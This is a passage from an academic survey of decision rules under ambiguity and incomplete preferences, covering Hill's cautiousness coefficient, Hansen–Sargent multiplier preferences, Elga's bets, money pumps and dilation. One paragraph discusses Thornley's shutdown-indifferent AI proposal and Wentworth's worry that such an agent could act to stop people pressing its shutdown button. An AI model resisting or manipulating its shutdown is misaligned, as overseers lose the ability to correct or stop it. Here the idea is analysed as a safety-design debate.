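The choice depends on the weights as well as θ. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75, the average probability is still 0.5, but it prefers the sure amount only when θ exceeds about 12. The threshold is higher because the beliefs near the middle of the range make the bets look less ambiguous.

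The model is attractive partly because it separates beliefs (μ) from the attitude to ambiguity (φ). However, an agent with exact weights can use them to average its probabilities for E into a single probability, and it is unclear why it shouldn't just use that. If it doesn't, it treats a 20% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance of the prize, which critics see as a failure to multiply probabilities.

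As Hill reports, Marinacci answered that the first-order beliefs describe physical randomness, while the weights describe the agent's ignorance about which physical process is at work. It can be reasonable to dislike this ignorance more than the randomness, particularly for someone who has less confidence in their judgements about which process is at work.

Hill tests this answer with three situations in which experts advise a policy maker. Suppose that in each of them they give E a probability of one half:

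1. E depends on a random process that the experts understand well, and they are confident in the figure.
2. E is already determined by facts they don't know, but they are just as confident in the figure.
3. E is again already determined, and they have no confidence in any figure but give one half when pressed.

In the first situation, all the weight is on the belief that p = 0.5. In the second and third, half the weight is on p = 0 and half on p = 1. With θ = 3.6, a bet on E is worth 0.5 in the first situation and about 0.19 in the other two. The model therefore allows different decisions in situations where the experts are equally confident, but requires the same decision in the second and third situations, even though the experts' confidence differs between them.

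A defender could accept the first result, since someone may dislike ignorance about facts more than randomness even when confident in the odds. The second result is harder to accept, because it brings back the problem of justifying exact weights.

Richard Bradley interprets the function φ as an attitude to objective chances. This avoids the difficulty about confidence, but it makes the agent's beliefs fully precise, so the model no longer covers the case where the evidence doesn't support a single probability.

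### More caution when more is at stake

Another approach lets the size of the set depend on the decision. In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking beliefs by their "epistemic reliability", meaning how well the agent's information supports them. Hill's theory develops this idea by giving the agent a series of sets of beliefs, each containing the one before, instead of a single set. The agent has high confidence in a judgement that holds throughout a large set.

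Hill compares the series to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at its centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that everyone accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leading group accepts. When little is at stake the agent may consult only the small inner group, but important decisions call for wider agreement. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, selects the set according to the stakes. Combined with the maxmin rule, this gives

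V(f) = min E_p(f) over all beliefs p in D(f).

For example, the agent may use probabilities of E from 0.45 to 0.55 when a unit of utility is a dollar, and from 0.25 to 0.75 when it is a million dollars. In the first case, either bet has a lower expectation of 0.45, so the agent bets. In the second case, the lower expectation is 0.25, so the agent takes the sure 0.4 million.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives an example in which someone has seen 15 draws with replacement from an urn, 9 of them black. She can accept or refuse a bet that pays $15 if the next ball is black and costs her $10 if it is white. Her utility is proportional to money, so the bet is worth 25p − 10 when the probability of black is p, which is positive if p is above 0.4. A one-sided statistical test rejects a proportion of 0.4 at the 10% significance level but not at the stricter 5% level. Suppose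 she keeps every probability that the test does not reject, using the 10% level for a small bet and the 5% level for one that is 100,000 times larger.

| Black pays | White costs | Significance level | Lowest plausible probability of black | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | $10 | 10% | About 0.404 | About $0.10 |
| $1.5 million | $1 million | 5% | About 0.36 | About −$100,000 |

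Under the maxmin version, she accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. Under a version based on unanimity, she prefers the small bet to nothing but cannot rank the large one. Hill describes two ways she can decide if she has to choose anyway. She can rely only on beliefs in which she has enough confidence for the stakes, like a government that bases its climate policy only on scientific certainties. Or she can also use beliefs she holds with little confidence, like an entrepreneur who follows a hunch.

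The rule partly answers the earlier objection that nothing in the data favours a 95% confidence interval over a 99% one. Higher stakes are a reason to use the wider interval, although they don't determine how wide it should be.

Independence fails here because multiplying all payoffs by the same number can change the preference. Hill accepts this and argues that betting odds can reasonably depend on the amount at risk. Someone who would pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins could reasonably refuse to pay $300,000 for one that pays $1 million.

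Transitivity may fail as well. Suppose the person moves from no bet to the large bet in 100,000 steps, each adding $15 to the prize and $10 to the possible loss. If the stakes of a choice are the largest difference between the two options in any state, every step has low stakes, so she takes them all and ends with a bet she would have refused if offered it directly. If the stakes are the largest possible loss, they rise with each step, and at some point she stops. Hill's theory permits both definitions. The second seems safer for someone who wants protection from large losses, because it includes what she has already risked and not just each increase.

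### Doubting a single model

All these rules assume that the truth lies somewhere in the agent's set of beliefs. An agent may suspect that it does not, even if the set contains just one belief. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for this case, drawing on methods that engineers use to control machines they cannot model exactly. The agent starts from a reference belief q and evaluates each option by

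V(f) = min {E_p(f) + λ × R(p‖q)} over all probability distributions p.

R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, a measure of how far apart they are:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they diverge. One can imagine an opponent who may replace q with any other belief but must pay a penalty for moving away from it. The number λ sets the price, so a low λ means that the agent strongly fears that q is wrong. This is the multiplier rule, and its minimum has a simple formula:

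V(f) = −λ × log Σ q(s)e^(−f(s)/λ)

Suppose the reference belief gives E a probability of 0.5 and λ is 1. The bet on E is then worth −log(½e^(−1) + ½), or about 0.38, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. The worst belief after penalties gives E a probability of about 0.27 and has a penalty of about 0.11. If λ is above about 1.2, the agent takes a bet instead.

Doubt about one model does not explain Ellsberg's three-colour urn. If the state is the colour of the ball and the reference belief gives each colour a probability of 1/3, the agent doubts the probability of red as much as that of black, although it knows the proportion of red balls. It is therefore indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

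Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised the rule in 2006 to any suitable penalty function c:

V(f) = min {E_p(f) + c(p)} over all probability distributions p.

Economists call these preferences variational. The multiplier rule uses relative entropy as the penalty. The maxmin rule sets the penalty to zero for beliefs in the set and to infinity for all others.

### Doubting the whole set

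A government choosing a climate policy may have several climate models, all based on serious science and all simplified. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call these structured models. The agent worries that none of them is correct, so it also considers unstructured models, which have no scientific motivation and serve only to test how badly things could go if the structured ones are wrong. (Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, had already made a similar distinction.)

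Their criterion measures each belief's distance from the nearest member of the set Q of structured models. With relative entropy as the distance, it is

V(f) = min {E_p(f) + λ × min R(p‖q) over q in Q} over all probability distributions p.

The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so the agent can work out the multiplier value for each model and take the lowest. For the bet on E, with Q containing the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 and λ = 1:

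1. Under a model that gives E probability q, the multiplier value is −log(qe^(−1) + 1 − q).
2. This is lowest at q = 0.25, where it is −log(0.842), or about 0.17.
3. The belief responsible gives E a probability of about 0.11, which is outside the set. The expected utility of 0.11 and a penalty of 0.06 add up to 0.17.

The bet against E has the same value, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. It would do so for every λ, because an option's value under this criterion never exceeds its maxmin value. As λ grows, the value of each bet approaches 0.25. The values also depend on the distance used. With the Gini index, a quadratic measure, and λ equal to 1, the criterion subtracts half the variance from the expected value under each model, and the bet is worth about 0.16.

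The agent's fear can lead it to reject an option that is better under every model. The bet on E is worth at least 0.25 under every structured model, but with λ = 1 the agent prefers a sure 0.2. The unanimity rule, maximality and maxmin all rank the bet higher. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, among agents using their criterion, only those using the plain maxmin rule always follow rankings that hold under every model. They interpret the maxmin agent as either knowing that the truth is in its set or not caring that it may lie outside.

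This is a real drawback, but it would be odd to distrust the set and still always choose what ranks higher under every belief in it. The distrust also has limits. With relative entropy, if every model gives one event at least as high a probability as another, the agent still prefers to bet on the first when the prizes are the same.

The axioms resemble those that Gilboa and colleagues used to join unanimity and maxmin, and consistency and caution again link two preference relations. The relation that may be incomplete now ranks f at least as high as g when f has at least as high a multiplier value under every model in Q. The main change is to independence: replacing one sure amount with another in a mixture cannot reverse a preference, but changing the mixture's proportions can. If changing the proportions could not reverse a preference either, the criterion would reduce to maxmin.

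As a result, the agent becomes more cautious as payoffs grow. With the same Q and λ = 1:

| Prize if E happens | Value of the bet | Value per unit of prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.03 |

If the alternative is a sure amount equal to a fifth of the prize, the agent takes the smallest bet and refuses the other two. This resembles Hill's rule, except that the change comes from the penalty rather than from a separate judgement about stakes.

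The criterion protects against wrong probabilities but not against neglected possibilities. Relative entropy gives an infinite penalty to any belief that assigns positive probability to an event the model gives zero probability. If every structured model gives some disaster zero probability, the agent ignores it however low λ is. For the same reason, the criterion does not protect against Bewley's surprises, which fall outside everything a person had planned for.

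Adding models to the set cannot raise an option's value if λ stays the same. But in an earlier version of their paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that a larger set might reduce the fear that all the models are wrong, in which case λ should rise. An agent with the single model p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 values the bet on E at about 0.28. If adding all the models from 0.4 to 0.6 made the agent trust the set completely, it would value the bet at 0.4. The criterion doesn't determine how much λ should change.

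### Who sets the parameters?

The main objection to all these rules is that each requires the agent to specify something extra, with no agreed way to choose it. Alpha-maxmin needs α, the smooth model needs φ and a set of weights, Hill's rule needs a ranking of beliefs and a cautiousness coefficient, and the multiplier and misspecification rules need λ and a measure of distance. In the example without a coin, the choice between betting and taking the sure amount often depends entirely on these specifications.

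One answer is that simpler rules have these parameters too, but with settings fixed in advance. The maxmin rule sets α to 1, and averaging makes φ a straight line. Both settings are convenient, but someone who thinks neither extreme is right has a reason to look for something in between.

Another answer treats the parameters as tastes, like an attitude to risk. Nobody expects everyone to share the same utility function, and researchers can estimate α from laboratory choices. Hill adds that beliefs and values may come from different people. On his view, experts should rank beliefs by confidence, without having to say how much more confident they are in one than another, and policy makers should decide how much confidence a decision of a given importance requires. He argues that maxmin and variational preferences do not separate these roles as cleanly, because their sets and penalties mix beliefs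 with caution.

This division of labour is useful, but it only settles who should answer the question. A minister deciding whether to build a flood barrier still has no obvious way to tell how much confidence the decision requires.

The agent could work out its parameter from easier choices. If it prefers a sure 0.4 to the bet on E but prefers the bet to a sure 0.35, its α is between 0.7 and 0.8, and it could use a value in that range for harder problems. This works only if the agent has already fixed its set of beliefs and is equally cautious about different subjects. Carrying over θ or λ takes more care because both depend on the units of utility. If the agent doubles all its utilities, it must halve θ or double λ to keep the same preferences.

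Looking at the belief that produces the minimum can also help the agent choose λ. With λ = 1, the agent evaluates the bet on E as if E had probability 0.11. If that seems too low, the agent can raise λ to 5, which brings the probability to 0.21 and the value of the bet to 0.23.

An adviser can also leave the parameter unspecified and report where the choice changes, as in a sensitivity analysis. "Bet unless α is above 0.7" helps someone who knows she is only mildly pessimistic. The corresponding threshold for θ is less helpful because it moves from 3.6 to about 12 when the weights on the beliefs change, and the evidence may not determine those weights.

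## Sequences of decisions and avoidable losses

A rule that gives sensible answers to separate questions may still leave an agent worse off than it had to be after a series of choices, even if its beliefs never change. For example, on Monday an agent takes a sure 0.4 over the bet on E, and on Tuesday it takes another sure 0.4 over the bet against E. It ends up with 0.8, but the two bets together would have paid 1 whether or not E occurred.

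### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga based his 2010 argument for single probabilities on a pair of bets with the same structure. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of H, say rain tomorrow, is between 10% and 80%. Someone offers the agent bet A, then offers bet B as soon as it has decided about A.

| Choice | H is true | H is false | Expected gain if H has probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
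| Bet A alone | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B alone | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming and that its opinion about H won't change in between. It cares only about money, and every dollar is worth the same to it. Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets would be irrational. He doesn't think the agent has to take both, since someone nearly certain of rain would do better with B alone.

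An agent with a single probability p never refuses both bets. It accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But the range from 0.1 to 0.8 includes probabilities above 0.6, for which refusing A is better, and probabilities below 0.4, for which refusing B is better. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to one bet at a time, therefore permit an agent with this range to refuse both.

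The same can happen with any range of probabilities. Bet B is equivalent to 25 tickets that cost $0.40 each and pay $1 if H is true, and bet A is equivalent to 25 tickets at the same price that pay $1 if H is false. If the agent's probabilities for H run from l to u, a bookmaker can price a ticket on H just above l and a ticket against H just above 1 − u. The agent may refuse each ticket, although the pair always pays $1 and costs only a little more than 1 − (u − l). The certain profit the agent can miss therefore grows with the width of the range.

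### Looking ahead

The agent's choices also depend on how it approaches a sequence. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. A forward-looking agent, often called "sophisticated", predicts its later choices and takes the first step that is best given those predictions. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, picks one and carries it out, even if a later step no longer looks attractive.

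A myopic maxmin agent refuses both bets, because A has a lower expectation of −5 and B of −7.5. A forward-looking one works backwards:

- If it has accepted A, accepting B as well guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves it with bet A alone, at −5. It would accept B.
- If it has refused A, accepting B is worth −7.5 and refusing B is worth 0. It would refuse B.

The first choice is therefore between both bets and neither, so the agent accepts both. *Unsharp sharpness*, by Sahlin and Weirich, defends the maxmin rule against Elga's objection. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point and says that Seidenfeld had made closely related points to him long before. He still objects that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a different problem from a loss under fixed beliefs.

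In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a maxmin agent accepts at least one of the bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H. He assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs, remembers what it has done, and is certain that its opinion of H won't change and that it will choose rationally later.

E-admissibility still permits refusing both A and B under these assumptions, because it permits either choice about B and the agent can't predict which it will make. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever it does about A. Accepting A then changes its expected gain by 15 − 25p, which is −5 when p is 0.8, so refusing A has the higher expected gain at that value. Once A is no longer available, refusing B has the higher expected gain when p is 0.1.

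Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, accepts the maxmin calculation but doubts that the agent can make the prediction it requires. She compares someone with imprecise probabilities to a person who glances at a large jar of sweets and must say whether it holds at least 150. The person will answer on a whim and could easily have given the other answer. Similarly, someone with a wide range of probabilities for rain on a distant date might buy a $1 ticket for $0.45 now and refuse it five minutes later. If people cannot predict how they will respond to bet B, they cannot reason backwards from that response.

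This is a good objection to the maxmin rule as an account of how people with vague opinions avoid refusing both bets. It is weaker against an agent that has deliberately adopted the rule and has a definite set of beliefs, because that agent can work out what it will do.

### Choosing a whole plan

An agent that compares whole plans at the start has four to choose from:

| Plan | Lower expectation | Largest regret | Best when |
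| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both | 5 | 7.5 | p is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept A only | −5 | 15 | p is at most 0.4 |
| Accept B only | −7.5 | 20 | p is at least 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 12.5 | Never |

E-admissibility now permits the first three plans and forbids refusing both. Maximality does the same, because accepting both is better than refusing both by 5 under every belief. The maxmin rule and minimax regret select accepting both.

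Bewley's agent refuses both bets if each comes as a surprise, because neither alone is better than the status quo under every belief. If it knows about both in advance, accepting both is the only plan that is better than the status quo under every belief, so inertia doesn't stop it from accepting them.

Minimax regret avoids the problem even when the agent is myopic. The agent could lose up to 12.5 in expected gain by refusing A and up to 5 by accepting it, so it accepts. It could lose up to 10 by refusing B and up to 7.5 by accepting it, so it accepts B too.

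A myopic agent of this kind can still lose money elsewhere, because its choices from pairs can form a cycle. With the three options that pay 2, 1 and 0 in different orders on red, black and yellow, a dealer could charge the agent 0.4 for each swap. After three swaps, the agent would have its original option back and be 1.2 poorer. If the agent foresees the offers and knows that a refusal ends them, it stops after one swap, because even after paying the fee it prefers its new option to the original.

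### Can an earlier refusal make a later bet obligatory?

Elga considers three ways an agent with a set of beliefs might make its second choice fit its first. One is to let its range of probabilities narrow. If the agent refuses A, its range shrinks to between 60% and 80%, and it then wants B. Elga's objection to this seems decisive. Someone who chose a rain poncho over a suede jacket would have to become more confident of rain, despite learning nothing about the weather.

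The other two leave the beliefs unchanged. One is that the agent might plan to accept B when it refuses A, and then keep to the plan. The other is that each refusal might be rational while the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has refused A before being offered B. Her beliefs and her possible gains and losses from B are the same as they would be if B were the only bet she ever heard about, so he thinks that B cannot be optional in one situation and required in the other. If Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans, a rule against breaking them seems to Elga as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

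It also isn't enough to say that refusing both is dominated, because, as Chandler points out, Sally never chooses directly between accepting both and refusing both. At first she chooses only whether to accept A, and being rational doesn't guarantee that she can bind herself to a later choice.

But the comparison with mirrors fails in one respect. If Sally reliably keeps her plans, she can be sure that she won't end up worse off than she certainly would have been under another plan, while leaving mirrors intact gives her no such assurance. Elga acknowledges that defenders of resolute choice argue this way, but he accepts the objection that keeping a rule when it no longer serves one's aims is a kind of rule worship. That objection is strongest when the plan requires something the agent now thinks is worse. Here Sally's beliefs permit her to accept B whether or not she has refused A, so her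 plan only settles a choice that her beliefs leave open. Elga is right, though, that keeping the plan cannot bring bet A back, so its value has to come from her being someone who keeps plans from the start.

Sarah Moss's theory is similar to planning. Her agent keeps its whole set of beliefs but identifies with one member of the set when acting, and seldom changes which one. Since little time passes between A and B, the agent will normally use the same belief for both and accept at least one of them.

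### Ellsberg's choices one after the other

Requiring every choice in a sequence to fit one belief has a cost. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, imagines two draws from the three-colour urn, with the first ball returned before the second draw. Before either draw, the agent chooses between bets I and II for the first ball and between III and IV for the second. If a prize is worth 1 and black has probability b, the pairs of bets are worth:

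- I and IV, the popular choices: 1
- I and III: 4/3 − b
- II and IV: 2/3 + b
- II and III: 1

The popular pair is best only if b is exactly 1/3, where all four pairs tie. Bradley then adds a third choice, between bet I and a version of bet II with a slightly larger prize. Someone who strongly dislikes ambiguity may still prefer bet I, but at b = 1/3 the improved bet II is worth more, so no single belief makes all three choices best.

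Moss's theory therefore can't accommodate this pattern, and Bradley shows that the same is true of rules proposed by Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, which also avoid refusing both of Elga's bets. Bradley points out that Ellsberg's choices are a common motivation for using sets of beliefs, so replying that a rational agent would not dislike ambiguity weakens the case for using a set at all.

E-admissibility applied to whole plans has the same difficulty. Maximality applied to whole plans avoids it, provided the agent cannot randomise. It permits the three ambiguity-averse choices, because no single plan beats them under every belief, and rules out refusing both of Elga's bets, because accepting both is better under every belief. The maxmin rule also allows the popular pair, but requires it only if the agent values each draw separately. If the agent adds the two draws together, II and III hedge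 each other, so together they are also worth 1 under every belief.

### Is refusing both bets irrational?

Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to imagine an agent that refuses both bets. Levi accepted that his theory permits refusing both. He saw no obligation to use the same belief in two separate decisions, and thought requiring it would make judgements of probability too rigid over time.

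Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets, and that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that a rational person can compare any two goods.

Elga's premise still seems right about the case he describes. An agent that knows both offers are coming and refuses both has given up $5 by its own standards. This is a reason to apply permissive rules to whole plans, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a single probability. Levi's position is more convincing when the second bet comes as a surprise, because the agent never had a plan to accept both.

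### Trading down between options that cannot be ranked

The simplest form of the problem of incomparable goods is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it started with. Suppose the agent has X and cannot rank it against Y. It swaps X for Y, then swaps Y for X−, a slightly worse version of X that it also cannot rank against Y.

In the four-option example, X could be the sure 0.4, Y the bet on E and X− a sure 0.35. The bet is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent can't rank it against either sure amount. A myopic agent that follows maximality may therefore swap X for Y and then Y for X−. If it repeats these swaps, accepting a slightly smaller sure amount each time, it could end up with barely more than 0.25.

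The agent can refuse to trade, because it doesn't prefer what it receives in either swap. This makes the money pump weaker than one against an agent with circular preferences, which sees every swap as an improvement. But an agent with complete and transitive preferences would not be permitted to make both swaps. If it thought the bet and the sure 0.4 equally good, it would prefer the bet to 0.35 and refuse the second swap.

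Inertia blocks the pump at the first step, but it can also make the agent miss an unforeseen gain. An agent who refuses the bet misses a sure 0.5 if somebody would later have offered that amount for it.

Another defence is never to take an option worse than one already turned down. The agent may swap the sure 0.4 for the bet, but must then refuse 0.35 because it gave up 0.4 earlier. An agent that started with the bet could accept the 0.35. What an agent may choose therefore depends on its history, which is what Elga objected to in Sally's case. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and it ignores future options. It allows an agent with a sure 0.35 to refuse the bet even if the agent knows that it could exchange the bet for 0.4 the next day.

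Choosing whole plans deals with both directions. A rule called dynamic strong maximality permits a plan at a given point only if:

1. the agent prefers no available plan to it, and it is not exactly as good as a plan already excluded on this ground;
2. no plan that was permissible at an earlier point was better.

In the money pump, the plan that ends with X− is impermissible at the start because keeping X is better. The agent may keep X, or swap it for Y and stop. Suppose its preferences are transitive and stable and it knows all the choices ahead. As it chooses, it loses some plans but gains no new ones, so a plan that was permissible at the start stays permissible. The second condition excludes any plan that is worse than one available earlier. The agent therefore never ends up with something worse than a result it could have chosen at the start.

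Unlike the strongest form of resolute choice, this never requires the agent to choose something it currently thinks is worse. The agent's history affects what it chooses only when its preferences don't settle the choice.

### Behaving as if preferences were complete

Critics of these defences object that they protect the agent by making it behave as if its preferences were complete. After swapping the sure 0.4 for the bet, it refuses 0.35, as if it preferred the bet. Once it has settled on a plan, an observer could predict the rest of its choices from a complete ranking, so the gaps in its preferences may seem to make no difference from then on.

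One run of choices doesn't show which other choices the agent was permitted to make. If it is offered 0.35, 0.4 and the bet on E, it may choose either 0.4 or the bet, and both remain permitted if a small bonus is added to the bet. No single complete ranking permits both options with and without the bonus, even if each run, once finished, fits some complete ranking.

This matters to Elliott Thornley's proposal for an artificial agent that has preferences between outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it is shut down at different times. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing its own shutdown. John Wentworth and others worry that it could settle on a plan at the start and then protect it, even by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. They care about what the agent does, so they are not reassured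 that another plan was also permissible. In one of their examples, an agent has X, cannot rank it against Y, and knows it can later exchange Y for something better than X. If it plans ahead, it has a reason to take Y first. In a similar case, it might cause or prevent a shutdown as a step towards a better outcome. Defenders reply that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty, and they agree that gaps in its preferences would not be enough by themselves to prevent this behaviour.

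Unforeseen offers can restrict an agent's choices further. Suppose it swaps X for Y, thinking this is its last decision, and is then offered X− for Y. If it compares X− with the X it gave up, it has to refuse, although it still can't rank X− against Y. This effect is limited if all options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked within a group and no pair ranked across groups. The best option in each group then remains permissible whenever it is available, however many unforeseen offers the agent gets.

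Sets of beliefs don't usually divide options so neatly. A sure 0.2 is worse than both the sure 0.4 and the bet on E, so it would have to belong to the same group as each of them, yet the agent cannot rank those two against each other. A weaker guarantee still applies if preferences are transitive and chance plays no part in the sequence. The choice then stays open between options that the agent cannot rank against each other, as long as no option it could ever face is better than any of them.

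## New information, wider beliefs and changed plans

An agent often learns something between one choice and the next. If it has a single belief, it uses Bayes' rule, so after learning D its probability for E becomes P(E and D)/P(D). If it has a set of beliefs, it usually applies the rule to each belief separately, leaving out any that gave D probability zero. Sometimes the agent's range of probabilities for E then widens no matter what it learns, and some agents would pay not to learn.

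### Updating one belief at a time

Suppose the agent's probability for E is between 0.25 and 0.75, and a forecaster who is right 80% of the time, whether or not E happens, predicts E. A belief that gave E probability p now gives it

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)),

so the new range is 0.57 to 0.92.

The agent keeps every belief, even though the forecast had a probability of only 0.35 under the belief with p = 0.25, compared with 0.65 under the one with p = 0.75. The main alternative is to drop the beliefs that predicted the evidence badly and then update the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with work by Wilson and by Cattaneo. For example, the agent might drop any belief under which the forecast's probability was less than 70% of its highest probability under any belief. It would then keep only values of p from 0.425 upwards, and its new range would be 0.75 to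 0.92.

This agent learns faster, and the method may also help with sets so wide that updating each belief separately never narrows them. But the agent has to choose the 70% threshold, and it may drop a good belief because of one unlucky observation.

### The painted coin

The philosopher Roger White described a case in which evidence makes a precise probability vague. You know nothing about whether some claim X is true, but I know. I paint over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Then I write "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. I toss the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

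Let x be the probability that one of your beliefs gives to X.

1. Before the toss, every belief gives heads a probability of 1/2.
2. If X is true, "X" shows when the coin lands heads. If X is false, "X" shows when it lands tails. So the probability that "X" shows is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.
3. The probability that X is true and the coin lands heads is ½x. Dividing by ½ gives heads a new probability of x.

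Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can your new probability of heads. If "not X" shows instead, the new probability is 1 − x, which has the same range. This is called dilation, which means that the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Dropping beliefs that predicted the evidence badly doesn't help here, because every belief assigned a probability of exactly 1/2 to "X" showing. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider both changing the updating rule and ruling out the sets of beliefs that lead to dilation. In later work they say dilation is not a good reason to give up updating each belief separately.

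### Is dilation a defect?

White thinks it is. If you know nothing about X, seeing "X" on the coin seems to give you no evidence about whether it landed heads. He also argues that if you know you will have a range from 0 to 1 whichever side shows, you should have that range now. But this would mean ignoring your knowledge that the coin is fair. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern describe the problem as a conflict between two widely accepted principles: deferring to known chances and deferring to the opinions you know you will hold later.

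James Joyce and others reply that a range of probabilities for heads leaves out much of what you believe. Seeing "X" and seeing "not X" lead to different sets of beliefs, even though the range for heads is the same. If a belief in the set gives X a probability of 0.9, its probability for heads becomes 0.9 when "X" shows and 0.1 when "not X" shows. The average is 0.5, so each belief's current probability for heads still equals its expected later probability. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) formulates another principle of deferring to one's better-informed self and proves that agents with sets of beliefs satisfy it.

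The evidence is also more relevant than it looks. It changes the probability of heads unless x is exactly 1/2, and you have no grounds for assuming that value. Committee members who disagreed about X would all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss and different probabilities after it, without any of them reasoning badly.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that if you know an event is independent of each possible piece of evidence, learning the evidence cannot dilate your probability for it. They argue that the most striking examples of dilation depend on fallacious reasoning or badly constructed models. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, show that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's general results about when dilation occurs are false, but this doesn't affect the calculation for White's coin.

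Returning to precise probabilities would prevent dilation, but Eva and Stern derive a similar loss of opinion for agents without numerical probabilities, using basic principles about judgements such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that". Their result suggests that dilation is more a consequence of allowing an agent to have no opinion than of using sets. Dilation seems defensible as an account of what to believe about the painted coin, but its effect on decisions is a harder problem.

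### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice for an agent with a single belief. The evidence is free if learning it costs nothing and leaves the options and their outcomes unchanged. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of D₁, D₂ and so on, and write E(f | D) for the expected utility of option f after learning D. Then

Σ_k P(D_k) × max_f E(f | D_k) ≥ max_f Σ_k P(D_k) × E(f | D_k).

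The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the option that is best now will still be available after any evidence, so the best option at that point is at least as good. Learning is strictly better if it might lead the agent to switch to a better option.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a simple example. One urn holds only black marbles and another only white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble comes from, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Taking the bet now is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. An agent that first learns which urn was selected will bet only if it is the black one, so learning before choosing is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5.

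The theorem doesn't cover evidence that changes the outcomes themselves. Learning who committed the murder before reading a detective novel may spoil the novel, so this evidence isn't free in Good's sense, even if it costs no money.

In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler use "Good's Principle" for the advice to delay a decision whenever one can first learn something relevant at no cost. After Good published his theorem, Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote to him with an example of dilation.

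### Paying not to look

Seidenfeld later studied free evidence under both the maxmin rule and E-admissibility. The problem already arises with the four options. Suppose the agent has the sure 0.4 and can spend it on the coin mixture, which gives the bet on E if the coin landed heads and the bet against E if it landed tails. Someone has tossed the coin but not yet shown it. The seller will pay the agent 0.05 to look at the coin before deciding, whether or not the agent buys.

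- **Buying without looking.** The mixture is worth 0.5 under every belief and costs 0.4, so the agent gains 0.10.
- **Looking first.** The agent now faces an ordinary bet with a lower expectation of 0.25. A maxmin agent won't pay 0.4 for it, however the coin landed, so it gains only the 0.05 for looking.

If the maxmin agent foresees this, it declines to look at the coin and gives up the seller's 0.05. This is a case of dilation, because seeing the coin widens the probability that the purchase wins from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.25 to 0.75.

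The cost can be much larger. In another version of Bradley and Steele's example, the two urns contain ten marbles each, and the agent knows only that ten of the twenty are black. The bet is worth 1 before the agent learns which urn was selected. Afterwards the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent refuses it and gets 0. The agent would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

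The same problem affects any agent whose preferences are complete but violate independence strongly enough. Suppose it prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. If it sees the result of the toss before choosing between A and B, it will choose A, and so end up with the coin toss it likes less. It would pay a small amount to choose before seeing the result. In the four-option example, A is the sure 0.4, B is the bet on E and C is the bet against E.

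### Permitting and requiring the refusal of evidence

E-admissibility gives a different answer. After looking, the agent may buy the bet or keep its 0.4, because each is best under some belief. Bradley and Steele argue that when a rule permits several later choices, the agent should treat each as something it might do. If it always buys after looking, it gains 0.15 under every belief, counting the seller's 0.05. If it never buys, it gains 0.05. Buying without looking gains 0.10, which is between those two amounts, so the agent may look or decline to.

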